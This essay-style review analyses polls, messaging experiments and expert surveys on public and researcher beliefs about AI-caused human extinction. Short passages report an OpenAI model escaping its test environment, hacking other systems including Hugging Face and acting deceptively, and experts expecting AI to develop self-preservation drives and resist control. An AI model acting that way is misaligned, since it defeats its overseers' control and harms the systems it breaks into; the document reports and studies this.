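The lowest figure comes from a poll in which YouGov (2025) asked people to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey for the magazine *The Argument* in which 3,008 registered voters were asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction. The question in the *Politico* poll was about the size of the risk. The highest figure is in Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which measured concern about future AI systems that "could potentially threaten human survival".

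| Poll | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, August 2025 | Which threats, up to three, are most likely to cause human extinction | 16% chose AI |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% said likely |
| YouGov, March–April 2026 | How concerned they are that AI will end the human race | 45% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Express Tribune, September 2026 | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
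| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | How concerned they are that future AI could potentially threaten survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

YouGov gave respondents three choices from a list of threats, so a person could consider AI very dangerous and still leave it out. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change, a pandemic and an asteroid. Republicans chose AI more often than Democrats did, by 18% to 12%, which looks odd beside the later polls. But 56% of Democrats used one of their choices on climate change, compared with only 12% of Republicans.

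*The Argument*'s question comes closest to asking what people expect to happen. When asked how concerned they are, some respondents will report how much they worry about extinction given how likely they think it is, while others will report how bad it would be. Someone who puts the chance at 2% could honestly answer "very concerned". Answers about likelihood and concern can therefore differ. In YouGov's second poll of 2023, 62% of Americans thought an act of God at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. For AI the shares happened to be close, at 44% and 46%. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, re-tested YouGov's findings that April in a poll of 2,444 adults, with separate questions about worry and about the chance of extinction within 10 and 50 years.

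Quinnipiac's wording is easier to agree with than YouGov's, because a future system that "could potentially threaten" survival does not have to end it. Quinnipiac also recorded an opinion from nearly everyone, while 18% of YouGov's respondents in spring 2026 chose "not sure". Leaving those people out raises YouGov's figure from 45% to 54%, which closes about a third of the gap with Quinnipiac's 73%. The softer wording and almost six months of news must explain most of the rest.

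In the *Politico* poll, 17% said "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. The headline figure of about two-thirds includes the people who chose "moderate", which might mean one chance in three to one person and one in a thousand to another. Without them, the total is 37%. "Almost certain" is also ambiguous, since some people may have meant only that a risk almost certainly exists.

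Headlines can also distort poll results. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* covers a survey of 1,770 adults that YouGov ran for Yahoo in October 2025. The article includes a "maybe" that the headline leaves out.

People also readily say they are concerned about threats that a pollster names. In the second 2023 poll, 25% were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity, and one in ten were concerned about all nine threats listed. Only 43% were concerned about human extinction in general, fewer than were concerned about extinction by AI, even though the general category includes AI. YouGov's explanation is that mentioning a specific cause makes the danger seem more real. In early 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming one, and 41% were concerned.

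Changing a question's wording doesn't always make a clear difference. In 2023 YouGov randomly gave respondents one of three versions of its question about a six-month pause. Of those given the plain version, 57% supported a pause. Support was 61% when the question quoted the technology leaders' fears, and 60% when it also quoted their critics. With about 330 people per version, those differences could easily be chance.

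Extinction ranked last among the sixteen possible harms from AI that YouGov asked about in its spring 2026 poll. Deepfakes concerned the most people (81%), and the reinforcement of social biases, which ranked just above extinction, concerned 65%. The contrast was greater in the share of people who were "very concerned": 63% about deepfakes, 45% about the replacement of jobs and 18% about extinction. When Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own.

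### Low priority, even among people who expect extinction

In *The Argument*'s poll, 27% of voters called extinction by AI likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. 25% of voters called extinction likely without putting AI in their top two, so only about 2% did both, or between 1% and 3% allowing for rounding. About 7% of the voters who expect extinction therefore rank AI in their top two, compared with 5% or 6% of all other voters. Expecting extinction seems to make almost no difference to whether a voter treats AI as a priority, and most of those who do are probably concerned about something other than extinction.

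The title of Jain's article says that these voters "don't care", which is a stronger claim than the numbers support. A person can rank an issue third and still care a great deal about it. Voters may also doubt that any candidate would act on it, and Witte's model suggests that people who see no remedy will avoid thinking about the threat.

Jain expects opinion to change quickly once the danger stops being theoretical, and compares AI with abortion. Polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results with Jain, worries that only a crisis would make AI a priority. The autumn of 2026 was a partial test, because extinction warnings and AI hacking incidents were in the news for weeks before an election. AI still came last among the reasons people gave for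 their vote, at 1% in Buchanan's polling. That figure gives no sign that AI had become a higher priority. It doesn't show a fall from the earlier 6% either, because that question asked people to name two important issues, which is easier than naming what decided their vote.

### Before and after the warnings of September 2026

Quinnipiac asked in March 2026, and again at the end of September after the warnings, whether AI would do more harm or more good in respondents' day-to-day lives. In September 53% said more harm and 34% said more good, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed since March. This does not rule out a rise in fear of extinction, because a warning that AI could kill everyone may not change people's views of how it affects their daily lives.

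Annenberg's survey found little overall change in opinion about AI before September. The share of people expecting a negative impact on the country went from 42% in February–March to 39% in June–July, and the share wanting more regulation went from 65% to 68%. Both changes are within the margin of error. About 1,300 people took part in each round, and 1,241 answered in both, so differences in who answered can explain only a small part of any change in the results. Individual answers changed more than the averages because many people changed their minds in opposite directions. The correlation between people's first and second answers about AI's impact was 0.64, where 1 would mean perfect consistency.

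Respondents did move in the same direction on new data centres in their own area. Over four months, opposition rose from 49% to 61%, and strong opposition from 31% to 44%. Among Republicans, total opposition rose from 39% to 54%. This was before the September warnings, and extinction is not an obvious reason to object to a local data centre. Public opinion on AI can evidently shift this quickly, but this shift concerned a visible, local effect of AI.

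Worry about AI appears to have risen in September. YouGov reported that month that American concerns were "rising quickly". In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* described growing worry after a week of warnings. The British had reacted to warnings before. In 2016, only 5% chose AI when YouGov asked for up to three likely causes of human extinction. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reports a sudden jump after six years of tracking. ChatGPT became widely known that year, and the Center for AI Safety published its statement. The jump brought Britain to about the level that YouGov found in the United States two years later with a similar list.

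The timing of these increases cannot show that extinction warnings caused them. In 2023, millions of Britons could try ChatGPT in the same months that they read about the statement. In September 2026, there were even more other possible explanations for greater worry. On the day it published the *Politico* results, The Express Tribune also carried a story about OpenAI's agents probing the software platform Hugging Face for weaknesses before a major hack. Quinnipiac introduced its findings by mentioning recent warnings about rogue agents. Trump was playing down the danger, and an election campaign was under way.

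The timing of a poll can also affect its results. News organisations commission polls about extinction when the subject is in the news, so those polls tend to measure public concern when it is highest. YouGov's low figures from late 2024 and early 2025 are valuable because they come from a period when the subject was getting less coverage.

### What people want done, and whom they believe

Most Americans want AI companies to slow down, and fewer want them to stop. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% chose slowing down and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that people preferred slowing development to stopping it, although most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. The *Politico* poll made people choose between pausing AI because it is already "good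 enough" and continuing to develop it for its benefits. They preferred the pause by 48% to 31%. Many people who wanted a slowdown probably chose the pause because it was closer to their view, so campaigners cannot count all of them as supporters of a halt. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% agree with the view in its title.

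Americans agree more about safety rules. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% were opposed. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 75% wanted more regulation and 4% wanted less. Since 45% in that poll were concerned about extinction, at least 30% of Americans must want more regulation without having that concern. Politicians who cite the demand for regulation as proof that the public fears extinction are therefore misreading it. People would probably still want regulation even if they stopped believing the extinction warnings.

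Americans are less sure which government should act. In Annenberg's first survey, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15% preferred the states and 33% did not know. But when YouGov asked about preemption, in which a federal law blocks state laws on the same subject, 40% opposed it, 31% supported it and 30% were unsure. Someone can want the federal government to lead without wanting it to stop the states from acting. By October 2026, most voters thought both the administration and Congress were taking the risks of AI too lightly, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

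Americans have little trust in AI companies either. In a Quinnipiac poll, 3% said they had a lot of trust in the leaders of these companies, 21% had some, 29% had not much and 45% had none. Even so, about half of the people in the *Politico* poll thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe their own warnings, while 26% thought they were marketing their products.

Americans trust politicians no more than they trust executives. In YouGov's survey on technology in early 2026, only 22% trusted politicians to use technology responsibly, the lowest figure for any of 14 groups and institutions, and well below banks, schools or the military. Half of Republicans trusted the US government to use it responsibly, compared with 29% of Democrats. Democrats are the voters who most want the government to regulate AI, yet they trust it less than Republicans do, although YouGov asked about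 using technology responsibly, which is different from regulating it well.

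## What experiments show about extinction messages and the public

Polls don't show how much of the public's worry about AI comes from extinction warnings. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether such warnings make people think AI is more dangerous, and whether they draw attention away from harm that AI already does. It used three survey experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 participants in all.

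### The distraction hypothesis

Critics such as Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argue that talk of human extinction diverts attention from biased decisions, deepfake pornography and misinformation, which suits the technology companies. Hoes and Gilardi, who cite these critics, call this the distraction hypothesis. If it holds for individuals, people who have just read about extinction should be less worried about AI's present harms than people who have not.

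The experiments ran online in February, May and June 2024. In May, half of the 3,000 participants were British and half were American. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read five about immediate risks or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* so that the style would be the same across groups.

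In February, participants rated how likely they thought AI was to cause a harm "or be capable of causing" it, a measure Hoes and Gilardi call capability. They then realised that the question mixed up a harm's likelihood with its severity, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In June they asked about capability, likelihood and impact. The table shows how far the extinction group's average rating differed from the control group's. An asterisk marks differences that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

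| What participants rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After reading the warnings, people rated AI as more capable of ending humanity, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They still thought it less likely to cause existential harm than immediate harm. In February, the extinction headlines also made AI seem more capable of immediate harm, the opposite of what we would expect if they distracted people from it. Perhaps reading that a technology might kill everyone makes it seem more powerful in every respect.

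The only sign of distraction came in May, when people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions across the three experiments, and at the usual threshold about three would look significant even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the May result fell just short of significance, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051 against a limit of 0.05. In June, with a larger sample, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms slightly higher. The published June figures are compatible with a fall of up to about 0.2 points, but not with one as large as May's. Extinction headlines may distract individuals a little, but there is no good evidence that they do.

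### What the null result leaves open

Participants rated each danger separately, so they could give both extinction and deepfakes nine out of ten. But newspapers have limited front-page space and legislative committees have limited hearing days, so one subject can displace another there even if nobody has stopped caring about either.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, also distinguishes effects on individuals from effects on institutions. It treats the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but leaves open how extinction talk affects institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. The review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can draw attention away from documented harms.

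Nobody has randomly assigned legislatures to hear about extinction, so the evidence on institutions is weaker. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that for the distraction argument to hold, talk of existential risk would have to make politicians focus on future developments, and that focus would have to reduce what they do about current harms. The paper finds these claims largely unsupported, partly because a 2023 analysis by Grunewald found that politicians and the public were not ignoring current harms as interest in existential risk grew. Grunewald's finding counts against the claim that extinction talk has silenced other concerns, but it counts less against the claim that attention to current harms would otherwise have grown faster.

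Hoes was cautious in her claims, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Reading five headlines once is also much less exposure than years of news coverage.

### From worry to support for a law

Before ChatGPT existed, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested an extinction message on Americans in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*. Some people read a sentence warning that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Of those people, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of people who read no such sentence and 59% of those who read a hopeful one.

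One sentence may be too little to shift opinion. Opinions moved much more in a May 2024 American survey experiment with about 3,000 people, which used mock news articles of roughly 400 words. An article on AI's risks to things like jobs, education and privacy lowered expectations of AI's effects by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, but raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by only 0.21 points. An article on AI's benefits improved expectations by 0.40 points without making people want less regulation. Neither article was mainly about extinction, so the experiment is better evidence of how far a page of news can shift opinion than of the effect of worst-case predictions.

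Johanna Roniger tested warnings of catastrophe more directly in her Oxford master's dissertation, which she summarises in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read an article explaining that future AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One article dealt only with the dangers, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope. The control group read no article.

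The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. Compared with the control group, the fearful article cut the share of people who called the existential risk "extremely low" to a third and raised the share who called it "extremely high" from 2% to 9%. It also produced the largest increase in support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

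The order was different for regulation. Roniger asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles increased support, and average support was highest among people who read the hopeful one. But the differences between the three were not statistically significant, so they don't show that the hopeful article was more persuasive. The experiment does suggest that a less frightening article can win at least as much support for a law as a more frightening one.

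Roniger's explanation is that readers of the hopeful article were more likely to think regulation would work and found the article more credible. Fear was still associated with more support for regulation, so the hopeful article seems to have made up for producing less fear by making readers more confident that regulation would work. Similarly, *How scientific consensus messaging promotes public support* (2026) reports that hope increased support for AI research more among people who thought scientists could work together effectively.

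This only partly fits Witte's model, in which a frightening message without a remedy makes people avoid the subject. Readers of the purely fearful article were more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information and start conversations about AI risk, although the effects were small. Roniger also did not vary belief in regulation at random, so people may have rated regulation as more effective because they already liked the idea.

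She also notes that she tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses, and that the articles, which she wrote herself, differed in more than their emotional tone. A description of promising safety work gives readers information as well as hope. To separate the effects of information and hope, a researcher would have to attach the same proposed law to every article and vary only how likely the law seemed to work.

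In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical rules for AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. People chose rules aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than rules aimed at innovation, and the preference was stronger among those who saw AI as risky. Lundgren and Tallberg randomly varied the rules but not people's worry about AI, so their result cannot show that increasing worry would make people more cautious. Worry and caution may both come from a general distrust of new technology.

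### Which warning people say would move them

Campaigners usually want people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues, the campaigners who favour messages about jobs and children, asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to do so. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

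The survey used maximum difference scaling. In each of 15 questions, people saw four of the messages and picked the most and the least compelling. This avoids a common problem with rating scales, where people tend to give everything a high score. Each person saw each message three or four times on average, and the ranking is based on thousands of these comparisons.

Among the themes, jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, but ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that it is not an effective theme for engaging the public.

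The method cannot support a conclusion that strong. Maximum difference scaling ranks messages against one another, and the study had no control group that saw no message. If a jobs message would lead ten people in a hundred to contact a representative, the extinction message would rank last whether it moved nine people or none, a difference that would matter a great deal to a campaigner. "Mobilise" here also refers to a choice on a screen, since nobody had to contact anyone.

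Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about a theme. One message, about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt reality, did so badly that it pulled down the mental-health average. People chose the other two mental-health messages as best about as often as worst. A different set of extinction messages could also have scored better. Still, jobs and children did well across several wordings, so their lead is less likely to be an accident of wording.

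A British experiment had a similar result. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a preregistered randomised trial that the Social Change Lab ran with 3,467 adults in March 2026. The researchers measured how willing people were to act after reading about various harms from AI. Human extinction mobilised people least, scoring 14 out of 100. The article compares this with a London protest in February 2026 by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk. About 300 people came, making it the group's largest protest so far.

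These rankings are consistent with Roniger's results, because an extinction message can work better than no message but less well than messages on other subjects. Roniger compared extinction articles with no article and found that they slightly increased people's intention to read and talk about the subject. Trippenbach and colleagues compared extinction messages with messages about jobs and children, and the extinction messages did worse.

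Averages also hide unusually strong reactions. A politician seeking a majority needs a theme that moves most people a little, but a new movement may need only a few thousand committed volunteers. In Roniger's experiment, the fearful article more than quadrupled the small group who called the risk extremely high. The case for plain extinction warnings depends a good deal on whether such people become activists, which neither her survey nor the message rankings can show.

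People who join a campaign over jobs may also want different laws from people who fear extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger about chatbots and suicide will lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, which could also reduce catastrophic risks. They concede that such a campaign could stop at parental controls or age limits. A law that covers only children's apps would do little to address worries about superintelligence, even if the message behind it won more signatures.

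### Promises and signatures

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that came closer to measuring what people do. It involved 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Participants read either no statement or a fictitious politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI. The statements dealt with jobs and the economy, not extinction.

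In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Participants could then choose one of three petitions to sign on Change.org, or none. The pessimistic statement had no significant effect on willingness to sign, while the other two reduced it by about three points.

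People can therefore support a policy without being willing to act, even after reading the same text. The participants had read that jobs were in danger and that the politician would protect workers. Some may have concluded that someone should deal with the problem, but not that they should do it themselves. Others may have doubted that a petition would achieve anything, which would again fit Witte's model.

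Almost 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did, or roughly one in fourteen of those who had said they would. Inconvenience probably explains part of the drop, because the polling company allowed the link only at the end of the survey, long after people had made their choice. But writing to a legislator takes more effort than following a link, so stated intentions to act are likely to overpredict letters and phone calls to a similar degree.

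Battiston and colleagues could not match signatures on the website to the statements people had read, so even this experiment does not show whether a warning changes the number of real signatures. It also does not show what effect an extinction warning would have had. However, Americans ranked jobs highest among the themes in the message test, and a pessimistic message about jobs still did not make people more willing to sign.

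### Before-and-after tests

Advocates have often reported much larger effects, usually from studies that question the same people before and after they see a message. In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of existential risks, tested news items this way. According to *AI X-risk in the News*, an item from *The Economist* raised concern by more than 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, or more than 25% of the range. The extinction headlines in the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi shifted answers on a five-point scale by only 6% or 7% of its range. A full news item may well persuade people more than five headlines do, but people who answer the same question before and after reading a warning can also guess what the researcher hopes to find.

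Asking people how much their own views changed is even less reliable. *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot in which participants read about AI's catastrophic risks for an average of three minutes. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. These figures may overstate the change, because people often give the answer that seems polite or expected, and few like to say that an alarming text didn't affect them.

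The Harvard survey by Kestin and Soares has the same basic weakness, but its audience heard some objections to the warning as well as the warning itself, unlike participants in most of the randomised experiments. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, and Kestin then questioned him for about 35, raising objections that Kestin had collected beforehand. One was that language models learn from human writing and so might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. Soares also had the chance to answer these objections.

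Most of those who answered both times (54) gave the same probability range, while 29 moved up and six moved down. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and people who raised their estimates tended to become surer of them. Those who said they had known little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 percentage points on average. But Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, and people impressed by the talk may have decided in hindsight that they had known little before it.

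### Counter-arguments and real incidents

Outside an experiment, people who are told that AI could kill everyone soon also hear that the idea is science fiction, or that regulation will hand victory to China. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, included such objections when it asked voters to choose between pairs of policies. Voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative on offer. Support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when voters could choose standards instead. The poll shows that support for rules can withstand one opposing argument in a question, but not whether it would withstand months of hostile advertising.

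In the summer of 2026, the opinion-research firm Engagious tested full scripts for and against AI safety rules in focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to record their reactions as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the optimistic script did badly. Participants did not believe its promises about health, food and the economy, or that AI would solve its own energy problem. However, the firm was looking for a persuasive case for safety rules, and a script written by AI companies might have done better.

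In July, the safety script supported its warning of catastrophe by citing AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the script instead described how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others, including the software platform Hugging Face, and acted deceptively. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Catastrophe now seemed plausible to people who would probably have dismissed it as scaremongering a few weeks earlier.

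The incident had what Kasperson and colleagues call signal value, because it seemed to show what was coming. Since so many of the warnings about extinction came from people inside the companies, the July results may also help to explain why worry about it had risen among liberals but not conservatives by September. But the focus groups were not a randomised experiment. Different people attended in August, and Engagious had changed other parts of the script, replacing a claim that AI makes people dumber and admitting that the danger sounded like Hollywood. A proper test would randomly assign people to hear the same script with either the executives' warnings or the incident.

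The July participants supported all six proposed measures, including risk tests and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. Extinction warnings could matter more for a measure that makes little sense without a risk of extinction, such as a halt to superintelligence. Roniger's results fit this idea, since fear was most effective at raising support for a pause but had no clear advantage for ordinary regulation.

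### How long an effect lasts

Most of these researchers measured opinion within minutes of showing participants a message. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their participants again about two months later. By then, the four groups no longer differed in their demand for political intervention or in their support for any specific policy.

The follow-up had only about a quarter of the original sample, or some 750 people per group if the groups shrank equally. A sample that small could easily have missed a remaining difference of three or four points, so part of the original 6.7-point effect may have survived. Between the experiment and the follow-up, Donald Trump won the American presidential election and the German government collapsed. About 40% of the participants also read at least one article or blog post on automation or AI in that time, and so encountered other accounts of the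 technology.

Supporters of extinction warnings can reasonably object that a single reading is a poor test of a message that a campaign would repeat over those two months. To measure the effect of repetition, researchers would have to send randomly chosen people several warnings over months, send some of them the sceptics' replies as well, and then count how many people contact a legislator.

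## What AI experts believe, and what happens when people are told

People who warn of extinction and people who dismiss the idea both say AI researchers agree with them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a treaty, refers to "a broad consensus in the field" that AI could cause a catastrophe and that the threat needs addressing. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers, "Our survey suggests not". Each side can cite a survey of thousands of researchers. Most researchers seem to agree that the risk deserves more work, but they disagree widely about how large it is.

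### Five per cent

The treaty proposal relies on a survey that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in October 2023. The group contacted everyone it could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before, and offered them $50 to take part. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report that 2,778 people replied, or 15% of those with a working address. Respondents were randomly assigned one of three versions of a question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The versions differed in the cause or the period they specified.

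| Cause of the extinction or disempowerment | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are two to three times the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high figures. The middle half of the answers to the first version spanned 19 percentage points.

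The second row is odd because researchers who were asked only about losing control of AI gave higher answers than those asked about AI advances in general. Losing control is only one way AI advances could destroy humanity, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. YouGov found something similar in the public, who worried more about extinction caused by AI than about extinction in general.

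Wording affected the researchers' other forecasts even more. Their combined forecasts gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but the chance that every occupation could be automated did not reach 50% until 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, uses this gap to illustrate how strongly framing influences expert surveys.

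Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objects that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Other critics suspect that researchers who already feared extinction were more willing to reply. Grace answers the second objection in detail in *FAQ*, a 2025 defence of the survey's methods. The invitation said only that the survey was about the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who answered any question finished it. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among people who had given the subject little or very little thought, the median answer was still 5%.

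This is good evidence that committed safety advocates did not produce the median. But it doesn't rebut Dietterich's objection, because people who have barely thought about a subject are especially likely to be influenced by what the question suggests when they suddenly have to give a number.

People who write "5%" may also not mean it. Ezra Karger and colleagues found that college graduates gave estimates of the chance of AI extinction nearly a million times lower when they first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and were asked to answer as "1 in X". Grace replies that a researcher who meant one in a million would more naturally write 0% or 1%, and knows of no other study that has found so large an effect. But Grace concedes that nobody can tell how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction, because the question included permanent disempowerment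 and some respondents said they had other outcomes in mind. A politician who says that researchers see a 5% chance of AI killing everyone is therefore going beyond the evidence.

### Three per cent

Karanam's article is based on a survey with a very different headline figure. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online and analysed 4,260 replies from June and July 2024. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which includes people who started the survey but didn't finish it. The analysed replies came from only about 4% of those invited.

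Respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Only 3% named existential risk. Another 4% wrote about keeping AI aligned with human values or under human control, and 1% about humans losing their power to act, so a broader definition of existential risk would give a somewhat higher figure.

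A researcher who considers misinformation certain and extinction 5% likely could easily name misinformation as the greater worry. Optimistic researchers can also see a serious danger. In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought that machines better than humans at every task would probably do more good than harm, but 48% of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction.

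The two surveys are therefore compatible, although neither supports the claim based on it. O'Donovan and colleagues show that few researchers consider extinction their greatest worry, but the others may still worry about it. The treaty proposal cites the 38% of researchers who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, but they are a large minority, not a consensus.

### Newer forecasts

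AI has changed a great deal since 2023, but it is hard to tell whether researchers' estimates have changed too. Grace ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by the end of October 2025. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) reports how 241 language models answered the same question, and it still uses the 2023 survey to represent human researchers.

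The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a panel of experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that they spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey, compared with about 15 minutes for Grace's respondents. But many of the panelists do not build AI. Of the 277 experts in the institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 63 were computer scientists and 57 worked in industry, while the other 157 were economists or research staff at policy think tanks.

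In May and June 2026, the panel considered a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's estimates for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work.

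| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Two experts could agree on how dangerous each scenario is and still give a lawmaker figures that differ by a factor of five, because they expect AI to improve at different speeds. In their written explanations, panel members also disagreed about whether a smaller disaster would come first and push governments to protect people.

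These estimates do not show whether experts have become more or less worried since 2023, because the questions covered different outcomes. A catastrophe could kill 10% of humanity without coming close to extinction, and the older question also included a permanent loss of human power, which might kill nobody.

A second group of experts gave far more alarming answers. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, who answered, saw how the group had answered and could then revise their views. They judged that, on current trends, 18 of 24 kinds of risk each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights (University of Queensland, 2026). The experts expected only five of the risks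 to remain above 10% if people took pragmatic precautions.

If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be about 85%. The standing panel's estimates were much lower. Its median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 15% chance by 2031, for a disaster that might kill only 50 people. The results are hard to reconcile unless the 18 risks overlap heavily, or the experts in the Delphi study were thinking of gradual financial losses and political harm that the panel's question left out. A campaigner and a sceptic could each quote a recent expert survey accurately and give a legislator opposite impressions.

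### More work on safety, but no agreement to slow down

Researchers agree more about the need for safety research than about the odds of disaster. In 2023, 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. They were divided about the speed of AI development. 35% said they would be most optimistic about humanity's future if progress were slower, 38% if it were faster, and 27% if it continued at its current pace. Campaigners could truthfully have told the public that most AI researchers wanted more work on safety, but not that most wanted a slowdown.

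*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found the same mixture of concern and doubt among 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, about 10% of those invited. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Of these respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% said that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Such people would more readily support a law requiring safety tests than one based on the belief that catastrophe is likely.

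### Whether doubters just know less

Field found that experts' opinions formed two clusters. Some experts see AI as a tool without goals of its own, which people can always switch off. Others expect advanced AI to develop drives such as self-preservation and to resist control. The first group knew less about AI safety research.

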